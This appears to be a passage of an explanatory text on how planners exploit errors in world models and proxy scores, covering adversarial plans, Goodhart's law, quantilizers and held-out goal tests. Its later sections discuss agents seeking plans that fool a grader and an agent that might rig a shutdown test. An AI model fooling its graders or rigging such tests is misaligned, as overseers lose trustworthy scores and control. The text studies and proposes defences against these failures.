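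$$m_n=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\; n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx .$$

Suppose all the candidate plans are equally good, and each plan's score has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero. The largest error is then, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations among 100 plans, 3.2 among 1,000 and 3.9 among 10,000. A planner that picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans therefore overestimates its plan by about 3.2 standard deviations, and the plan is no better than one picked at random. Decision analysts call this overestimate the optimizer's curse.

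Searching does pay when the plans really differ. Let the true scores also follow a normal distribution, with standard deviation *τ*, and let the errors have standard deviation *σ*. On average, a fraction *τ*²/(*τ*² + *σ*²) of any plan's apparent lead is real. The best-looking of *n* plans is therefore better than an average plan by the first of these amounts, and looks better than it is by the second:

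$$\text{real gain}=\frac{m_n\,\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}},\qquad \text{overestimate}=\frac{m_n\,\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}.$$

With *σ* = 1, this gives:

| Spread of true scores, *τ* | Best of 100: real gain | Best of 100: overestimate | Best of 1,000: real gain | Best of 1,000: overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.1 | 0.8 | 9.2 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1/3 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 3.1 |
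| 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 3.2 |

If the plans' true scores vary three times as much as the errors, checking ten times as many plans adds about 2 to the true score. If they vary only a third as much as the errors, it adds less than 0.1, and nearly all of the apparent improvement is error.

In this model, a longer search at worst wastes time. But a longer search does harm when the largest errors belong to bad plans. Suppose the planner estimates the score of nearly every plan exactly, with *τ* = 1, but one plan in 1,000 has a true score of −5 and an estimated score of +5.

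| Plans sampled | Average estimate of the chosen plan | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.4 | −2.0 |

Suppose one random plan in 1,000 exploits an error and so scores higher than every sound plan. A search over ten random plans would include such a plan about 1% of the time. A search over 1,000 would include at least one 63% of the time, and would then choose it. CEM and gradient descent could find one much faster than random sampling, because they move towards plans that already score well.

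### Adversarial plans in released world models

Tian and colleagues found this pattern in real planners. They compare it to a known weakness of image classifiers, where an image adjusted until the classifier is confident that it shows a cat may look nothing like a cat. They call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails when executed.

To find such plans, they ran each planner once per problem and, after every round of the search, executed its current plan in the simulator from the original starting position. On DINO-WM's Wall task, where the agent must pass through a door, CEM's success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds. It fell to 39% after the usual 30 rounds and to 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The decline was much smaller with LeWorldModel, from 68% to 64% at moving a cube and from 80% to 77% in Two-Room.

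Success rates understate the damage, because a search can solve some problems in later rounds while losing others. Tian and colleagues therefore count the problems that the planner had solved after an earlier round but failed with its final plan. On Wall, this was 64 of 122 problems, or 52%. They call this share the adversarial rate and measured it for thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. It was between 14% and 68% in seven combinations and at most 8% in the other six.

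Tian and colleagues tested whether adversarial plans can be recognised before they are executed. For problems that CEM had solved at some point, they tried to distinguish later plans that still worked from those that failed. They evaluated each warning score by the probability that a random failing plan is scored as more suspicious than a random working one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Warning score | Wall | Moving a cube |
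|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance of the predicted end from the training data | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest planned action | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the training range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The first three scores use only the predicted future, which the search has already selected because it looks like success. Nearly all the predicted endings of adversarial plans were as close to the training data as real images are.

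The planned actions are a slightly better sign that a plan is adversarial. On Wall, some adversarial plans use actions larger than any in the training data, and limiting actions to the recorded range raised success from 39% to 52%. But on the cube task, where only 3% of actions were out of range, the limit left the adversarial rate at 16%. The adversarial plans there combine ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicts. In Two-Room, the limit almost eliminated adversarial plans but lowered success from 77% to 70%.

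Much of the trouble on Wall came from a mistake in the data. In the recorded images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the stored positions it moves only one. DINO-WM learned both rates, so it predicted changes in position that were half as large as the real ones, and the search exploited this by choosing actions that were too large. The model's error on validation data was normal. Correcting the positions and training the model a little further raised CEM's success rate to 82% and cut the adversarial rate to 5%. The same extra training on the original positions hardly helped.

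Because of this mistake, the Wall results are a poor measure of how badly a planner does with sound data. Four of the seven high rates come from Wall, although Tian and colleagues traced the cause only for DINO-WM. The other three come from LeWorldModel on the cube task and on reaching with a two-joint arm, where Tian and colleagues report no such mistake. The Wall result is still a useful warning, because a team that checked only validation error and success with replanning would probably have missed the fault.

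### Reading the actions back

A plan includes its actions, so the model's predictions can be checked against them, whereas an adversarial image has nothing comparable to check against. Given two consecutive latent states predicted by the model, an inverse dynamics model, like the one that turns generated video into actions, can estimate what action would normally connect them. If that estimate differs greatly from the planned action, the prediction is probably wrong. Tian and colleagues call this the round-trip check.

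The tested world models predict one state for every block of five actions, and the states at the start and end of a block don't determine the individual actions. In open space, for example, the blocks (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and (3, 2, 0, 0, 0) both move the agent five units. The check therefore recovers only the sum of the actions. In Two-Room, a small network explained 96% of the variation in these sums, while a network trained to recover the separate actions did no better than guessing their average.

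Let *s*(*a<sub>t</sub>*) be the sum of the actions in block *t*, *g* the network that reads it back, and *H* the number of blocks. The mismatch *r* and the new cost are

$$r=\frac1H\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big\lVert g(\hat z_t,\hat z_{t+1})-s(a_t)\big\rVert^2,\qquad C'=C+\beta\,\frac{\mathrm{sd}(C)}{\mathrm{sd}(r)}\,r .$$

The two standard deviations, taken over the plans in the current round, put the cost and the mismatch on the same scale, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. If a block's actions add up to 9 but its predicted states look like those of a block whose actions add up to 5, the squared mismatch is 16. The check only has to penalise adversarial plans more than good plans, by enough to outweigh their misleadingly low cost, and does not have to identify every one.

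The table gives success rates for a single search without replanning. For MPPI, the success rates are for a sampled plan, while the adversarial rate is for the average plan.

| World model and task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success alone | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWorldModel, two-joint arm | CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
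| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWorldModel, cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWorldModel, cube | CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | CEM | 14% | 71% | 75% |
| LeWorldModel, Push-T | CEM | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWorldModel, Two-Room | CEM | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWorldModel, Two-Room | MPPI | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM, Push-T | CEM | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM, Push-T | CEM | 0% | 92% | 88% |
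| DINO-WM, maze | CEM | 0% | 100% | 92% |

The check added only 0.2% to CEM's planning time on Wall and 3.1% on the cube task, and the world model needed no retraining. With replanning, it still raised success on the cube task from 70% to 81%, but on Wall only from 88% to 89%, because that benchmark stops each search after ten rounds, before the plans get worse. The gain was also small for the two-joint arm, whose movements don't depend simply on the sum of the actions. The check tends to worsen the results of planners that already work well, so Tian and colleagues recommend first measuring the adversarial rate on about 50 problems.

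To help explain the gain, Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidate plans from a single round on Wall and compared their predicted and true costs. Without the check, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two plans was real after ten rounds, but only 44% was after 20. With the check, 80% was still real after 20 rounds. This share corresponds to *τ*²/(*τ*² + *σ*²) in the model above. It probably falls because the remaining plans differ less in how good they are as the search narrows, while the prediction errors remain.

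The check can miss prediction errors when the predicted movement still matches the planned action. If the gripper closes beside a cube and the model wrongly predicts that the cube will follow, the predicted hand movement may still match the planned one. The search also minimises the mismatch, since it is now part of the score. When the search ran for 60 rounds instead of 30, success on Wall with the check fell from 76% to 65%, perhaps because the search had begun to find plans that pass the check but still fail.

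### Ensembles, penalties and better data

Even when stopped at its best round, CEM reached only 56% on Wall and 68% on the cube task. Choosing that round also requires test problems with known results. Sampling three times as many plans per round brought no significant gain.

Another remedy is to train several predictors and penalize plans on which they disagree. Suppose three predictors give one plan scores of 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9, and another plan scores of 0.5, 3.5 and 1.0, where lower is better. The second plan has the lower average, 1.67 against 2.00. Adding the standard deviation of the three scores raises the second plan's total to 2.98 and the first's to only 2.08, so the planner chooses the first. Tian and colleagues tried this on Wall with five predictors and reached 61%, well above plain CEM but below the round-trip check. A likely reason is that predictors trained on the same wrong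 positions make the same errors, so their predictions agree. Ensembles are better suited to errors caused by scarce data, because those errors differ between predictors.

A planner can also penalize uncertainty, with or without an ensemble, by giving worse scores to plans that enter regions where the model predicts poorly. This works only if the uncertainty estimates are reliable for the plans the search considers. Developers can also correct the world model itself by training it on perturbed trajectories, including ones chosen to make it fail. They need to know the true outcomes of those trajectories, and a new search may find errors that the perturbations didn't cover.

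### Using the model only to rank proposals

A planner can also limit what it uses the model for. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that a world model can be good enough to choose between sensible plans and still be a bad guide for improving them. If the model overestimates every plan's score by the same amount, it still ranks the plans correctly. Gradient search, however, depends on how the error changes as the actions change, and it moves toward actions whose scores the model overestimates more.

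They tested this on H-JEPA's three-level model of the maze with a four-legged robot. At 720 points, they executed the plans that gradient search had reached after different numbers of steps. The true distance to the sub-goal fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first ten search steps and was 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance kept falling, and the gap between the true and predicted distances nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

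At each of 300 points, they then executed eight plans from each of three sources, all starting from the same simulator state. One source was a network that proposes actions for a given goal. A random choice would find the best of eight plans 12.5% of the time.

| Source of the plans | Correlation of predicted and true ranking | Model picks the best of eight | True error of the plan picked | Average underestimate of the error |
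|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 12% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recorded actions from similar states | 0.41 | 27% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Learned proposals | 0.28 | 22% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

The same model ranked recorded and proposed actions usefully, but it ranked the results of its own search no better than chance. Part of this difference is expected, since each of the eight search results was already the highest-scoring plan from a search, and they probably differed little in quality. A good ranking also doesn't guarantee a good plan. The model ranked the recorded actions most accurately, but they had not been chosen for the current goal, so even the plan it picked was poor.

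CriticJEPA builds a planner on this. At each level of the hierarchy, a proposal network trained on recordings generates up to a few hundred plans, and the planner uses the frozen world model to pick one. A variant first improves every proposal with five gradient steps, adding a penalty for moving away from the original actions. In the maze, H-JEPA's search succeeded in 67.6% of trials. Executing a single proposal succeeded in 44.7%, using the model to pick a proposal in 78.7%, and the five-step variant in 89.1%. The five-step variant used 26 times less computation than H-JEPA's search. On one of the maze models, two gradient steps worked better than none or twenty.

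In the maze, letting the model choose among proposals nearly doubled the success rate of a single proposal, so the model's choices clearly helped. In the cube task, a single proposal already solved every trial, compared with about half for H-JEPA, so the gain came from the proposal network alone. The method mostly considers actions like those in its recordings, which makes it safer than open search but also unlikely to find a very different solution.

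### Four ways for a wrong score to fail

Perfect predictions would remove the prediction errors described so far, but not errors in the score, such as the latent distances that send the agent towards a wall or the camera that shows a photograph of a diamond. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, which usually says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which this happens. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner might be meant to keep a living room clean, while its planner scores plans by how much dust the robot collects.

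| Kind | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score is the goal plus unrelated variation, and selection favours both | The route that collects the most dust gets some of it from behind a cupboard, where nobody minds it |
| Extremal | The score tracked the goal in ordinary situations, but not in extreme ones | A ten-hour route goes on collecting "dust" by wearing fibres off the carpet |
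| Causal | The agent's own action breaks the link between score and goal | The robot knocks over a plant pot and collects the soil |
| Adversarial | Somebody else with different aims influences the score | A cleaning firm paid by the gram brings in dust from outside |

The regressional kind is the selection effect again, with the error now in the score. Manheim and Garrabrant model the score as the goal plus normally distributed noise, and they point out that the effect occurs with any inexact measure. It is usually the mildest kind, because a higher score still means a better result on average. The example with one bad plan in 1,000 is closer to the extremal kind, where more search can make the result worse.

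Better knowledge does not prevent the causal kind. The planner may knock over the pot because it correctly predicts that the soil will end up on the carpet and then in the dust container, which raises its score.

### When optimising a proxy does harm

All of this leaves open when an imperfect score, or proxy, does more harm than good. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, examines a proxy that counts only some of the things people care about. In his example, a world has two good features, *x* and *y*, and its true value is *x* + *y*. Resources limit them to combinations with

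$$2^x+2^y\le 20,\qquad x,y\ge 0,$$

and the proxy counts only *x*. Suppose the world starts at (3, 3), with a value of 6. At first, some resources are unused, so *x* can rise to 3.58 without any loss of *y*, and the value rises to 6.58. From then on, every gain in *x* comes at the expense of *y*. The proxy is highest at (4.25, 0), where the true value is only 4.25.

Neth builds on a theorem that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell published in 2020. Suppose increasing any feature uses up some of a shared, limited resource, and the proxy always rises with the features it counts. When the proxy reaches its maximum, every feature it leaves out is at its lowest possible level. If any of them were higher, the optimiser could reduce it slightly and use the freed resource to increase a feature the proxy counts.

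This need not be a disaster. From a start at (2, 2), with a value of 4, the same optimisation still ends at 4.25, a slight improvement. Neth therefore adds two conditions:

- If every best possible world keeps some omitted feature above its minimum, maximising the proxy can't produce the best world.
- If some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every world with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one, maximising the proxy ends up worse than doing nothing.

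For a robot that carries cups, the proxy might measure speed and omit care. If moving carefully always takes extra time, a strong enough search will choose a plan that takes no care at all. Whether the owner would then be better off without the robot depends on how many cups it breaks. The theorem is less worrying for things the planner can leave intact without lowering the proxy score. Breaking a vase far from the robot's path wouldn't raise that score, although the planner isn't rewarded for protecting the vase either.

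Neth prefers his conditions to the one Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used, which excludes any value function with a limit on how bad things can get. His conditions are easier to believe, but they describe only where optimisation ends, not how soon the harm begins. A planner with a small search budget may never get that far.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) measured how often the true reward rises and then falls as a proxy is optimised harder. They generated many small environments, such as grids and random networks of states, each with a true reward and ten proxies that differed from it by varying amounts. The true reward declined at some point in 19.3% of the experiments. This figure includes declines of any size and depends on the choice of environments, so it is a poor guide to how often a particular robot would fail.

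Their explanation resembles Neth's example. At first, the optimiser can improve the proxy freely, and if the proxy roughly agrees with the true reward, the true reward improves too. When the optimiser reaches a limit on what is possible, it has to turn and follow that limit, which may reduce the true reward. This is less likely the more closely the two rewards agree.

Stopping the optimisation in time would prevent the loss, and Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule that provably does so in their setting. Neth suggests a simpler rule for practice, which is to stop when things get worse, improve the proxy and start again. This assumes that somebody can tell when things are getting worse, and that the optimisation is the cause. A vacuum cleaner's owner would notice soil on the carpet, but might not notice slow wear to the fibres for years.

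### The case against searching for highly rated plans

A more radical response is to avoid building such a search at all. In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, the AI researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, objects to two common designs. In one, an agent tries to find plans that a separate grader will rate highly. In the other, it searches all possible plans for the one that scores highest on a fixed function. If the grader estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, the agent aims for a high estimate. Some possible plans get a higher estimate by misleading the grader than any plan gets by producing diamonds, and a capable enough search will find them.

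Simplifying the goal doesn't help much. The same problem would arise with planting flowers or moving a strawberry, because it comes from how the agent uses the grader. Improving the grader doesn't solve it either, since no plan that a capable agent could devise must be able to fool it. The system would use resources both to find plans that fool the grader and to guard against them.

TurnTrout illustrates the alternative with two children. One wants to do whatever his mother would judge to be hard work, and the other wants to work hard. They behave alike when young, but as the first child gets cleverer, he finds ways to win his mother's approval without working. The second child could also misjudge what counts as hard work, but he has no reason to look for such mistakes and would want to correct any he noticed.

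Some replies question whether anyone can do without the search. One commenter wrote that if planning is a useful ingredient of AI, somebody will have to work out how to get its benefits safely, unless everybody agrees not to use it. TurnTrout answered that he was not objecting to planning itself, and gave the example of a person going to the shops, who considers perhaps three plans and uses judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing. Another commenter argued that an AI system that searches less thoroughly would lose to one that searches more. TurnTrout replied that a complete search wastes effort, because the agent has to defend its own judgement against plans it would be wiser never to consider.

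A stronger objection is that a limited search can also turn up a misleading plan. People talk themselves into cults and destructive ideologies, sometimes while honestly trying to answer hard questions. An AI system that did as much thinking as a whole society might come across such ideas as often as that society does. TurnTrout accepted that this made dangerous thoughts seem more common, but maintained that it matters whether an agent stumbles on them or looks for them.

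Other critics doubt that the second child escapes the problem. If a designer gives an agent a slightly wrong idea of diamonds, the agent will pursue that idea and see no mistake to correct. The conflict between the score and the goal then becomes a conflict between the agent's values and the designer's. This objection seems right, because no arrangement of the agent's motives guarantees that they match what the designer meant.

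TurnTrout's criticism applies to the planners in the experiments above, since they search only for low predicted cost. Their results suggest that the danger is real but varies in degree. CEM lost half of its solved problems on one task and none on another. CriticJEPA's results support the advice to keep most of the plan space out of the search, but they don't test the claim about the two children, because CriticJEPA's world model is still a grader and its proposal network has no values of its own.

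### Sampling from the better ordinary plans

A quantilizer limits the search without changing how plans are scored. It starts from a distribution of ordinary plans, such as those people have carried out, and ranks them by score. It then picks one at random from the top fraction *q* (the top tenth if *q* = 0.1) instead of taking the best one.

This gives a guarantee that holds however wrong the score is. No plan can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the ordinary distribution *P*, so for any harm *h* that is never negative,

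$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[h]\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[h].$$

In the earlier example, one plan in 1,000 had a true score of −5 and an estimate of +5. Taking the best of 1,000 plans gave an average true score of −2.0. A quantilizer does better unless *q* is very small:

| Fraction *q* | Chance of a bad plan | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.7 |
| 1% | 10% | 1.9 |
| 0.1% | 100% | −5.0 |

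The right *q* depends on how common bad plans are, which the designer doesn't know. The guarantee is also only relative to how often ordinary plans are catastrophic. If one ordinary plan in 10,000 is catastrophic, a quantilizer with *q* = 1% may choose a catastrophic plan once in every 100 decisions, which is unacceptable for an agent that makes thousands of decisions.

A quantilizer's results also depend on the ordinary plans it samples from. If a robot's ordinary plans were random sequences of motor commands, even the best 1% would probably achieve nothing. Recorded human behaviour is a much better source, but if no one has ever solved a task, the top 10% of human attempts won't solve it either. Quantilizers therefore suit tasks that people already do fairly well and would like done somewhat better.

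### Testing a plan on goals it was not optimised for

A designer can detect a plan that exploits a badly specified goal with a test similar to the one machine-learning engineers use for overfitting, in which they test a model on data kept out of training. The designer describes the goal in more ways than the planner needs, including what the result should look like, what a sensible plan would involve and what should follow from success. The planner uses only some of these descriptions, and the designer checks the finished plan against the rest.

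Suppose a tenant wants a warm living room, and the planner's goal is for the thermometer to read 20 degrees within two hours. The held-out descriptions are that the far corner of the room is also warm and that the room is still warm ten minutes after the heater goes off. Holding a candle under the thermometer meets the planner's goal but neither held-out description. Running the heater meets all three. Failing a held-out description is a signal to stop and rewrite the goal.

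The test is informative because the search has not optimised the plan to pass it. It gradually becomes less informative if a designer keeps adjusting the goal until some plan passes, just as test data does when an engineer keeps tuning a model on it. The descriptions also have to fail independently. If they all rely on one camera, a plan that puts a good photograph in front of the lens will satisfy every one.

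A capable planner might know about the test and treat it as an obstacle. To prevent this, the proposal makes the agent's goal conditional. The agent should pursue the stated goal if it is correctly specified and shut down otherwise. To find out which applies, the agent works out what plan it would make if it had only the stated goal and no test to pass, then checks that plan against the held-out descriptions. It should want an accurate answer rather than a favourable one, as a patient does from a medical test. As a precaution, the designer can make the agent prefer shutting down, so that if it did rig the test, it would do so in order to shut down.

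One critic pointed out that an agent with preferences between outcomes will usually have a reason to influence which one it gets. It may try to fail the test if it would rather shut down, or to pass if it would rather continue. The reply given in the proposal is that the agent can have such a preference and still need the true result to know what to do. That works only if the designer can write "correctly specified" into the agent's world model as a fact that its actions can't change, and nobody has shown how to do this in a learned model.

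Another critic warned that the test would also reject good solutions that nobody expected. For example, a heat pump in the next flat might warm the room through the wall, but the test would wrongly reject this solution if a held-out description mentioned a hot radiator. The reply was to hold out only descriptions of what the tenant wants, such as a warm far corner, and not guesses about how the agent will achieve it. This allows unusual solutions but leaves fewer descriptions to test with.
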